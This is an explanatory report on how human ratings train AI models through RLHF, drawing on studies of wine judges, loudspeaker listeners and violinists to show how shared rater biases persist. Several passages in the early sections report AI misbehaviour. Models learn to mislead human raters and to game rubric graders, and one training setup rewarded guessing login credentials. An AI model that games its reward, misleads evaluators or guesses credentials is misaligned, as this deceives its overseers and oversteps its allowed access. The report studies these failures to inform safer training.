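# How expert judges are fooled, and what that means for training AI on human feedback

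## How human ratings train AI models, and two ways a rater can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful, so it depends heavily on the people who judge the outputs.

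Wine competitions, orchestras, scientific journals and courts depend on judges in much the same way. Researchers have run experiments on those judges and repeatedly found that trained people respond to things that have no bearing on quality, such as the colour of a wine or the name at the top of a manuscript. In this report, a *rater* is a person who scores an output or chooses between outputs, whether at a wine fair or on an annotation website. An *expert* is a rater with training or professional experience in the thing judged. An *irrelevant cue* is a feature that changes the rating but has no bearing on quality.

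### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, from its language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them using a set of about 13,000 prompts. For each prompt in a second set of 33,000, contractors ranked four to nine machine-written answers from best to worst, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

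The comparisons then have to become scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from the 1950s. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

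These scores come from the *reward model*, a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose answer 1 and 1.31 if the rater chose answer 2, so less probable choices change the scores more.

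This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown with it, and all of them may be wrong. A reward model therefore learns which answers raters prefer to others, rather than which answers are right.

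In the last stage the language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody rates these answers by hand. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the first term is the average predicted rating of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for drift: it measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep training from pushing the reward model's score too far.

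Training on human ratings worked well. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. These results are also ratings, and OpenAI found all the raters through the same vendors.

### Quality, rating and prediction

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the quality a developer wants ($R^*$), the rating a person gives ($R^{\text{human}}$), and the reward model's prediction of that rating ($R^{\text{train}}$). Establishing $R^*$ typically takes one or more experts without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. $R^{\text{human}}$ usually comes from one person in a hurry. Training uses $R^{\text{train}}$, a cheap approximation of $R^{\text{human}}$.

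A reward model's predictions can differ from people's ratings when the model has quirks that no person shares. Lambert mentions language models that learned to repeat rare words because the reward model happened to score them highly. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model to score highly on the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. These failures are fairly easy to catch, because a second reward model or a person reading the output can expose them.

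Ratings can also differ from quality, without the usual warning sign. If people mistake confident answers for correct ones, a good reward model will predict those mistaken ratings, and the person who inspects the finished system will make the same mistake. Raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*. Wen and colleagues consider it less harmful when it fools only the reward model, since people can still reject the output once they recognise it as bad.

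### Errors that average out and errors that stay

A simple equation shows where a rating can go wrong:

$$s = q + b \cdot c + e$$

Here $s$ is the rating and $q$ is the quality. The variable $c$ is 1 if the output has the irrelevant cue and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is the number of points the cue adds when quality stays the same. If a long answer deserves more points because it contains more, those points belong in $q$. The last term, $e$, is *random error* from causes such as the rater's mood, a lapse of attention or a tired palate. It differs from one rating to the next and is zero on average. The term $b \cdot c$ is *systematic error* to the extent that raters share it, because it then shifts all their ratings in the same direction.

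Suppose answer A has a quality of 70 and no cue, while answer B has a quality of 66 and a cue that adds 6 points to its rating. A is better, but its expected rating is 70 and B's is 72. Suppose also that the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging $n$ independent ratings divides that standard deviation by the square root of $n$, so averaging 100 ratings reduces it to 0.5 points. The last two rows of the table are for a large set of answers whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Half of these answers have the cue, regardless of their quality.

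| | One rater | Average of 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of random error $e$ | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Cue effect $b \cdot c$ for answer B | 6 points | 6 points |
| How often B, the worse answer, wins | 61% | 99.8% |
| Correlation with a repeat of the same rating | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The worse answer wins slightly more than half the time with one rater and nearly always with a hundred, because the extra raters remove the noise that sometimes let the better answer, A, win. If some raters liked length and others disliked it, part of the effect would cancel, leaving only the average weight they give to length. The bias that matters for training is therefore the one raters share.

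The fourth row is *reliability*, how closely a rating repeats when the same rater, or here the same panel, judges the same item again. The fifth is *accuracy*, the rating's correlation with quality. The cue's effect on ratings counts toward reliability, because a rater who adds six points to every long answer does so the second time as well. In this example, adding raters brings reliability close to 1, but the correlation with quality never rises above 0.80.

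Agreement between raters also doesn't reveal a bias they all share. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors outside it 69.6% of the time. The reward models thus predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did. But if all 40 contractors shared a taste for long answers, that would raise all three figures.

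A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry model learns such a taste from the raters. If two answers are equally good but raters score the longer one 0.4 higher on the reward scale, they choose it 60% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns to add 0.4 for length. More comparisons make that estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the score more generally as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using.

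Systematic and random errors affect training very differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic programs that grade answers during training, explains that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, while a random error has no pattern to learn. For example, a checker might randomly accept 20% of wrong answers (its *false positive rate*) and reject 10% of right ones. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. Right answers still earn more, though the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

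*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on two small language models, using a checker whose mistakes the researchers could set. When the checker flipped rewards at random, training took longer but ended at about the same performance. When it rewarded any answer that contained a certain keyword, right or wrong, training stalled or collapsed, depending on the keyword. Consistently rejecting correct answers, such as all those in English, only slowed training. In this experiment, then, consistent errors did serious damage only when they rewarded wrong answers. Because the researchers programmed these errors, experiments on people are needed to find out whether human judgement contains anything as easy to find as a keyword.

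### Why developers turn to experts

The usual reason for asking people to compare answers, which Lambert gives, is that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plausible for a short poem, but less so for a long program or advice on a drug interaction, where a rater without the relevant knowledge can judge little beyond how the answer reads. Wen and colleagues say the gap between what is correct and what looks correct widens as tasks become more complex. In their disputed experiment, human approval rose after RLHF, but correctness barely improved.

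The obvious response is to hire people who know the subject. According to Lambert, much of the human work that developers now buy is writing prompts and doing difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do, and buyers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. He says one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers who pay the difference get better information about $q$.

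Expertise should certainly help there, and it may also reduce $e$, but it doesn't necessarily reduce $b$. Experts have learned many associations between surface features and substance. Most of these are useful, but they may cause a cue that usually accompanies quality to sway an expert more than a novice. Training may instead teach people to ignore such cues. We can't tell from the equation which of these happens, so the experiments on wine judges, musicians and forensic examiners are useful.

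### What supplies the reward today

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks, which compare a final answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. For other tasks, an AI model may compare answers or grade one against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. A rubric might add one point for naming the right diagnosis and subtract one for inventing a source. Lambert reports that NVIDIA has combined human preferences with AI feedback in several models and that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms that the company engages workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. The balance between human and AI ratings used to train the newest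 models is not public.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". In the equation, people have a large $e$ and a small $b$, and AI graders the reverse. The claim about AI data is well founded. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that AI graders respond to the order in which answers appear and to the wording of their instructions, so their errors are neither uniform nor independent. The claim that human data is low-bias is harder to accept as stated, because Lambert's own chapter on preference data warns that the opening words of an answer sway raters disproportionately, and lists flattery, length and formatting as further sources of bias. Human bias may be low compared with that of AI graders, but it can't be assumed to be small.

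Newer sources of reward have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model trained against a rubric learns to pass it as the grader applies it, whatever the rubric's writer intended. In one comparison, judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Automatic checks can go wrong too. Anthropic found that some of its training environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related behaviour then appeared in environments outside that training. The company removed the faulty environments from later runs.

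### A judge under search

Training may not need a perfect judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of AI graders, and compared each grader's verdicts with those of much more expensive models. Training with one inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, produced on average 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each test. The researchers acknowledge that the expensive models only approximate the truth, but the practical result is encouraging.

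In the same experiments, the graders Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference models about equally well on difficult medical questions. Both scored about 0.76 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. Yet training with Gemma produced some of the strongest results in the study, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than it had been without such training. Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that they measured agreement on a fixed collection of answers, whereas the answers change as training proceeds.

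A judge who is reliable on ordinary work may still fail when rating answers to train an AI model. Wine judges and journal referees mostly assess work by people who weren't trying to exploit their weaknesses. Training generates thousands of answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common, so an error that inflates the score of one ordinary answer in a thousand can come to affect many more, provided the model can produce whatever triggers it. The risk depends on which errors expert judges share, how large those errors are, and how easily someone seeking a higher score could trigger them.

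## Wine judges: repeated samples and dyed white wine

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in California, wondered how his wines could win gold at one competition and finish near the bottom at another. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's commercial wine competition to let him study the judges' consistency.

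### Three glasses from one bottle

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Hodgson tested 65 to 70 expert judges each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines in a series, and Hodgson had hidden three glasses from the same bottle among them.

A perfectly consistent judge would have given those three glasses the same score. About a tenth of the judges came close, scoring all three within one medal group, such as silver. Another tenth sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another a gold. Judges were more consistent on wines they disliked than on wines they liked. Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores between its possible sources, and found that only about half of the panels had based their awards solely on the wine.

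Grouping scores by medal makes the judges look a little less consistent than they were. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, cites an international standard that awards bronze from 80 points, silver from 85 and gold from 90. On that scale, a judge who scores one glass 89 and the next 90 has moved from silver to gold on a one-point difference. Going from bronze to gold takes at least six points, which is harder to excuse. Tasting conditions also differed slightly between the three glasses. Bodington mentions the aftertaste of the previous wine, a tired palate, temperature and time in the open glass as reasons why a judge might score identical samples differently. If the order of the wines varies from panel to panel, these effects behave like random error.

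Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, reviewed repeat tests of this kind and put the average correlation between a judge's two ratings of the same wine at about 0.5, the same figure as for the single rater in the previous section's worked example. Roughly half the variation in a judge's scores therefore comes from factors that don't carry over to the next tasting.

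The other half does repeat, and different judges share much of it. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) compared the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' ratings, but he could not distinguish about 10% of the judges from people scoring at random. His 2023 review returned to these data and reported that most correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.3 and 0.7.

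Those figures allow a rough estimate of what a panel gains. If two judges' scores correlate at $r$ on average, the average scores of two similar panels of $k$ judges should correlate at

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For panels of four, $R$ is 0.63 when $r$ is 0.3 and 0.90 when $r$ is 0.7. According to a UC Davis summary of a 15-year Australian study, combining the scores of three expert tasters made ratings of red wines more consistent, although the benefit was less clear for whites.

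Repeating a wine within a flight without telling the judges is a simple safeguard for competitions, but *Wine stars and bars*, an article on how to combine critics' ratings, describes the practice as extremely rare. Each judge therefore usually rates a wine only once, and nobody can tell from a single rating how much of it was luck.

### Gold in one competition, nothing in the next

Hodgson (2009) compared results for more than 4,000 wines across 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold-winning wines received no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold in one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold in another.

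Chance could produce this many gold medallists. If each competition gave gold to 15% of its entries at random, a wine entered in four competitions would have a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of winning at least one gold. A producer who kept entering would probably win one eventually.

The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine competition dismissed the findings as "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. A better objection is that competitions differ in ways that would lower the agreement between them even if every judge were perfectly consistent. They recruit different judges, whose tastes may be stable but different, and some may award medals more freely than others.

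Hodgson's result also seems to conflict with the correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges at a single competition. The difference may arise partly because judges at one event taste wine from the same bottles under the same conditions, and partly because judges agree more about poor wines than about good ones, as the State Fair repeats suggest. If so, a panel could reliably reject the bad wines but choose gold medalists from the rest almost at random.

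Both studies mainly found random error, and neither could have detected systematic error. An experimenter has to change an irrelevant cue while keeping the wine the same to detect that.

### A white wine dyed red

In the best-known experiment on wine tasting, *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) dyed a white wine red with grape dye. They began by feeding 15,000 tasting notes into a program that groups words by how often they occur together, ignoring their meaning. The notes came from a French wine journalist, a French wine guide, the American critic Robert Parker and a French winemaker. In all four collections, the program first separated the vocabulary of red wine from that of white.

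Tasters have few words that describe only smells, so they name an object that has the smell. The objects they named for red wines were mostly red or dark, and those for white wines were mostly yellow or pale. In the French journalist's notes, for example, the program placed all 151 uses of "honey" and all 103 uses of "lemon" with the whites. It placed about 84% of his 309 uses of "cherry" and 87% of his 173 uses of "raspberry" with the reds.

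This pattern could be innocent, because red wine might really smell of cherries. The researchers therefore ran a tasting in two sessions, a week apart. In the first, each taster smelled and tasted a white Bordeaux and a red Bordeaux, listed words for their odours, and said which wine had each odour more strongly. In the second, the taster got the same list back in alphabetical order, along with two new glasses. One held the same white wine, and the other held that white wine with two grams per litre of added anthocyanins, the pigments that make grapes red. The taster again assigned each word to one of the two glasses.

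The tasters mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red a week earlier, and stopped using their white-wine words for it. Morrot and colleagues concluded that, in this task, the senses contributed a negligible amount compared with the taster's knowledge.

The 54 tasters were undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux's Faculty of Oenology. They had more training than an ordinary drinker but weren't experienced judges. Retellings often describe them as more expert than they were. *Visual cues can be deceptive*, an article from the Italian food and wine publisher Gambero Rosso, calls them "even the most refined experts". The mistake is understandable, because professionals did write the tasting notes in the first half of the study.

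The design also has limits, because a forced choice between two nearly identical things is good evidence of a bias's direction but poor evidence of its size. A taster who found no raspberry in either glass, or the same trace in both, still had to give "raspberry" to one of them. The two wines differed only in colour, so even a slight influence from the colour could decide nearly every word.

The dye may not have been entirely neutral either. The researchers tested it by giving 50 other people sets of three opaque glasses, two with the same wine and one with the other, and asking them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers in 300 trials, and they got 120. Morrot and colleagues judged the difference insignificant and treated the dye as odourless. But by the usual calculation, people who were only guessing would score 120 or more about 1% of the time, so some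 of them may have noticed a difference. A score of 120 is what we would expect if people could tell the wines apart in a tenth of the trials and guessed in the rest. That effect seems too small to explain such a thorough change of vocabulary, but it would take a better control to rule it out.

### The same wine in black glasses

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003) supplied that control in *The Nose Knows*. They recruited 29 New Zealand wine experts, including 14 winemakers and viticulturists and six wine judges or critics. Each expert smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe each. They then smelled 16 more glasses, half of them clear and half black, and rated each for all four words on a line from "absent" to "extreme". Each glass held the Chardonnay, the Pinot Noir, the Chardonnay dyed red, or the Chardonnay tinted gold to look older.

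This design deals with both problems. Raters could answer "absent", so they did not have to assign a word to a wine. The dyed wine contained the same dye in the black and clear glasses, so any smell of the dye could not explain a difference between the two.

The experts rated the red-dyed Chardonnay lower on their white-wine words when they could see its colour than when they couldn't, but they still rated it higher on those words than on the red-wine ones. This is a much milder result than the one from Bordeaux. The gold tint had no detectable effect. Parr and colleagues caution that averaging the ratings may have hidden one, because an older-looking wine might seem more buttery and less fruity, and the two changes would cancel out.

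Other laboratories have since found the same colour effect. Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red wine?*, repeated the experiment with a German white wine, using ratings because they considered the original forced choice flawed. Their tasters found red-wine odours stronger in the white wine when it was dyed red. In black glasses, which hid the colour, the same tasters still detected some of those odours in the white wine, though more weakly than in a real red. The researchers suggest that colour directs attention. A wine has many odours at once, and a taster who sees a red wine notices the ones associated with red wine. If so, a taster who reports cherries in a dyed white wine may be exaggerating an odour that is really there.

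Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *SENSORY EVALUATION OF WINE AROMA*, tested the effect of colour without using dye. A panel of experts rated 48 red and white wines from around the world, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. Once the experts could see the colours, their ratings for citrus, green fruit and stone fruit generally rose for the white wines and fell for the reds. Ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak generally fell for the whites and rose for the reds. The clear glasses always came second, so practice could have contributed, but it's hard to see why practice would move the ratings for reds and whites in opposite directions.

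Other tests with dark wine glasses are evidence against the claim that smell hardly matters. Morrot and colleagues themselves estimated that people who smell a wine without seeing it can tell red from white about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a later experiment, experts and novices sniffed 18 wines from dark glasses and sorted them into red, white and rosé. Both groups could identify the reds and whites but not the rosés. When a trained panel described the same wines, it also named yellow and orange things for the whites and dark things for the reds. So the colour-related words in the tasting notes partly reflect how the wines smell.

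Colour can mislead people more with rosé, which is hard to recognise by smell. *Fake rosé news* (Wright, 2019) describes an experiment in which 168 people tasted a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to match the rosé. Tasters' most typical aromas for the white wine were green apple and pear, but for the dyed version they were strawberry and rose. Experienced tasters judged the dyed wine to be more like the rosé than like the undyed white.

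Colour shifts what trained people report smelling, and in a predictable direction. The evidence doesn't support the popular claim that experts cannot tell white wine from red.

### From aromas to scores

A taster who writes "cherry" where "lemon" would be more accurate hasn't necessarily given the wine a higher score. Morrot and colleagues did not ask whether the dyed wine was good. In the rosé experiment, people liked the dyed wine less than either of the real ones, so adding dye to win a medal would have lowered the wine's score. They also found it harder to describe than the real rosé, perhaps because its colour and smell did not match.

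In *Perception of quality and complexity in wine*, Parr, Grose and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing a wine's colour affects experts' judgements of its quality. Twenty-two wine professionals, with an average of 18 years in the industry, rated 18 New Zealand Pinot Noirs in clear and in black glasses. Pinot Noir is paler than most red wines, and some evidence suggests that judges mark it down for this. Seeing the colour did not greatly influence the professionals' judgements overall, although it did affect their ratings of wines at the top and bottom of the range of price and quality. All the wines were red, so the experiment tested only differences in shade. The result is still a reason not to assume that a cue that changes judges' descriptions will change their scores as much.

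Labels change scores. Bodington reports an experiment in which Ashton told tasters the wrong origin for some of their wines. Tasters rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and rated Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey.

Price has a similar effect, at least on ordinary drinkers. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) gave 20 volunteers the same Cabernet Sauvignon at two stated prices, $10 and $90. They rated it more pleasant at $90, but the difference disappeared when they tasted it again weeks later without prices.

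Competitions can deal with both of these by hiding the bottle. Colour is harder to hide, and few judges use black glasses. Colour is also often useful, since judges can learn something from it about a wine's age and grape variety.

### Does expertise make it worse?

People who have learned more about what a wine's colour means might be easier to mislead with it. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which Pangborn, Berg and Hansen added colouring to white table wines and asked people how sweet the wines were. The colour influenced experienced tasters more than inexperienced ones.

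Parr and colleagues expected to find the same for smell, and repeated their own experiment with 23 people who drank wine at least monthly but had no training. Black glasses significantly changed how the experts rated the dyed wine, but had no significant effect on the novices' ratings. That fits the prediction, but a significant effect in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The novices also showed little sign of being immune to the dye. They rated the dyed Chardonnay slightly higher on red-wine words than on white-wine words, which the experts never did. They were less accurate than the experts on every wine, and tended to do even worse when they couldn't see the wine. The researchers concluded, against their own hypothesis, that the experts had relied more than the novices on what was in the glass.

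Written descriptions seem to sway experts less than novices. International Wine Challenge's *How verbal descriptions enhance wine flavours* reports on an experiment in which some tasters were given a written description of the aroma with the wine. Social drinkers were more easily influenced, but experts still guessed a lower price for a Riesling when its description mentioned petrol.

None of this shows whether the colour effect grows with training. The experts in Parr's experiment had a smaller random error $e$ in the equation for ratings, and this alone would make a colour effect $b$ easier to detect in them than in novices with inconsistent ratings. The smaller random error would also make the experts better judges overall, though a larger share of their remaining errors would be systematic.

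Experts can also use their knowledge to infer a cue that the experimenter has hidden. Nguyen and Durner served 48 wines in black glasses, including three oak-aged Chardonnays. The experts could not see the wines' colour, but they rated these three higher in red and dark fruit than the unoaked whites. Nguyen and Durner think the experts associated oak with red wine, inferred the wrong colour from the smell, and then found the fruit they expected in a red. Someone who had never learned to associate oak with red wine would have had no reason to make that mistake.

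## Listeners who can see: loudspeakers, violins and music competitions

A taster can often learn something about a wine from its colour, but a listener learns much less about a loudspeaker's sound from its brand or price. Brands and prices are also easy to hide, so audio researchers can run the same test *blind*, where listeners do not know which product they are hearing, and *sighted*, where they do.

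In *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* (2009), Sean Olive recalls joining the American audio company Harman International shortly before 1994 to introduce blind testing. Some of its marketing, sales and engineering staff objected that, as trained audio professionals, they could not be influenced by what they saw. Olive and his colleague Floyd Toole tested this claim.

### Four loudspeakers and a screen

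Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, had 40 Harman employees rate four loudspeakers on a ten-point scale. Twenty-five rated them blind, with a cloth screen in front of the loudspeakers. The other 15 could see the loudspeakers and were told each one's brand, model and price. The researchers counted 18 of the 40 as experienced because they had taken part in controlled listening tests before.

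Two of the loudspeakers, G and D, were large, expensive Harman models that differed only in the circuit that divides the signal between the drivers. T was a competitor's $3,600 model that the audiophile press had praised. S was a small, cheap, plastic Harman system that had done surprisingly well in earlier tests, and Toole and Olive included it to check the honesty of the sighted listeners. All four played the same recordings at the same loudness. Toole and Olive then moved the loudspeakers to different places in the room and repeated the test.

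Listeners in both groups preferred G and D to the other two. Blind listeners had no clear preference between S and T, but sighted listeners preferred T. Loyalty to their employer, Harman, can't explain this preference, because Harman made S. Many of the sighted listeners admitted afterwards that they had expected S to sound inferior.

A loudspeaker sounds different in different parts of a room, and moving the four loudspeakers greatly changed the ratings from listeners who could not see them. These listeners had no clear preference with the first set of positions and strong preferences with the second. Listeners who could see the loudspeakers gave nearly the same ratings in both.

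The first section's equation, $s = q + b \cdot c + e$, cannot describe this, because it assumes that the rater still responds fully to quality. Here the listeners responded less to the sound, so quality needs a weight of its own:

$$s = w \cdot q + b \cdot c + e$$

Suppose that moving a loudspeaker makes it sound 2 points worse. A listener with $w = 1$ lowers the rating by 2 points, and a listener with $w = 0.1$ lowers it by only 0.2. In the second case the cue has displaced the signal. This is harder to correct than a fixed bonus for length or price, which an analyst who knows the amount can subtract. If raters have stopped responding to quality, their ratings contain very little information about it, even after the bonus is subtracted.

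Toole and Olive suggest another possible reason for the steady ratings. Sighted listeners knew that loudspeaker G in the second round was the one they had rated in the first, and may not have wanted to contradict their recorded opinion. Blind listeners could not easily match their earlier ratings in this way. Either way, the sighted ratings were more consistent from round to round but reflected less of what the listeners could hear. Someone who compared the tests only on reliability would have chosen the sighted one, even though it was the worse test.

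A second experiment tested the same four experienced listeners in the same seats, first blind and then sighted. In the blind test the loudspeakers' ratings were close, with D and S slightly ahead. Once the listeners could see, their ratings of G and D rose by an amount equivalent to a moderate preference on the rating scale. T rose slightly and S fell slightly. Differences between listeners can't explain these changes, since each listener took both tests. Practice might have contributed, because the blind test always came first, but it is hard to see why practice would lower the rating of only S, the cheap plastic loudspeaker.

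These small experiments give moderately good evidence that sight reduced the effect of position, but only suggestive evidence that it reduced the effect of the music. In the first experiment, chance would produce such a large difference between the blind and sighted responses to position about 3.5% of the time, or 5.3% by a more cautious calculation, which is just over the usual limit of 5%. The four repeat listeners also responded less to position and to the choice of music when they could see, but neither result met the researchers' own standard for significance. The larger experiment showed no clear sign that sight reduced the influence of the music.

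Toole and Olive concluded that sight influenced experienced and inexperienced listeners about equally, but their sighted group had only eight experienced and seven inexperienced listeners, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The second experiment is better evidence that experience does not guarantee protection from visual bias, since all four of its listeners were experienced and seeing the products still changed their ratings. In a later summary, Olive said that experienced listeners were more consistent but no more immune to visual bias.

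The participants all worked for the company that made three of the four products, and the researchers wanted that company to adopt blind testing. But the researchers also measured the loudspeakers, and the measurements fit the blind ratings, in which T had no advantage, better than the sighted ones. S performed respectably, while the sound of T varied with direction in the frequency range of the human voice. According to Olive, one of the two large models had a circuit designed for supposedly German tastes, but listeners heard a negligible difference between the two, so Harman replaced them with a single European model.

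The four loudspeakers were all fairly good, as Toole and Olive point out. Sight would probably have mattered less if one had been terrible.

### Training the ear

Taking part in listening tests differs from learning how to listen. For *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners*, Olive (2003) had 12 trained listeners and 256 untrained ones rate four loudspeakers over 18 months. The untrained listeners were students, audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, and professional audio reviewers.

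Olive measured performance with the F statistic, which compares how much a listener's ratings differ between loudspeakers with how much they vary for no apparent reason. A listener who consistently gives each loudspeaker its own score has a high F. The trained panel's average was 3 to 27 times higher than the averages of the other groups, including the professional audio reviewers. Yet all the groups generally preferred the same loudspeakers, and the most popular had the flattest frequency response, meaning they reproduced low and high notes at even strength.

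This is good evidence that training reduces the random error $e$. An employer could replace a large untrained panel with a much smaller trained one and expect similar preferences. But Olive compared kinds of listener, not blind and sighted tests, so his result does not show that trained listeners can ignore a price tag.

Training also helps people hear very small differences. Audio engineers have argued for decades about whether anyone can distinguish high-resolution recordings from ordinary CD quality. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments with more than 400 participants. The participants answered correctly in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3%, when guessing would give 50%. Averaging by participant gave 52.7%.

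That effect is tiny, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. We would expect it if people heard a difference in about one trial in 15 and guessed in the rest. Participants did much better in experiments that had trained them, for example by explaining what to listen for, playing examples and giving them their results in practice sessions. Reiss acknowledges that some small experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the average too high. He also found that flaws in the published experiments more often hid a difference than created a false one.

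### Can a blind test hide a real difference?

Many audiophiles distrust blind tests for this reason. In a comment on Olive's 2009 article, Ulrich Horbach argued that removing the context makes people worse at judging, so differences they clearly heard before seem to fade. He added that short comparisons favour obvious differences in tone over qualities that matter more after months of listening. Alan Sircom, editor of *Hi-Fi Plus* magazine, wrote that sighted tests can reflect how people actually choose and use equipment.

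Olive replied that researchers can train their listeners and run blind tests for as long as they like. He agreed with Sircom that sighted tests are useful for predicting what customers will buy, because customers see brands and prices. The 1994 experiment also answers Horbach's first point, since its blind listeners responded more to real changes in the sound than its sighted listeners did.

The objection is stronger when the difference is very small. In the best-known test of high-resolution audio, *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop* (2007), Meyer and Moran played high-resolution discs either directly or through a device that reduced the signal to CD quality. Over about a year, audiophiles, recording engineers, students and others, some using very expensive equipment, tried to identify which version they were hearing. They were right in 276 of 554 trials (49.8%). Meyer and Moran concluded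 that listeners could not detect the CD-quality step at normal listening levels, and that anyone who disagreed now had to prove it with a controlled blind test.

Reiss lists several reasons for caution. Some of the discs may not have contained any high-resolution sound, the equipment varied, and most participants had no training. A test with 554 trials would also fail to detect a real effect about half the time if people could pick the right version 53.3% of the time, the average in Reiss's analysis. The audiophiles and professionals in Meyer and Moran's test scored 52.7%, which is consistent with both guessing and an effect of the size Reiss found.

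A blind test can miss a real difference if it is short, noisy or badly prepared, so a null result from such a test is weak evidence that no difference exists. The remedy is a longer blind test with trained listeners. If the listeners could see the labels, more of them would report a difference, but nobody could tell whether they had heard it.

### Old violins and welders' goggles

Violinists have believed for two centuries that the instruments of Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" sound better than new ones. Few had compared them without knowing which was which. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences among old and new violins*, gave 21 experienced violinists three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The old violins were worth about $10 million in total, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones.

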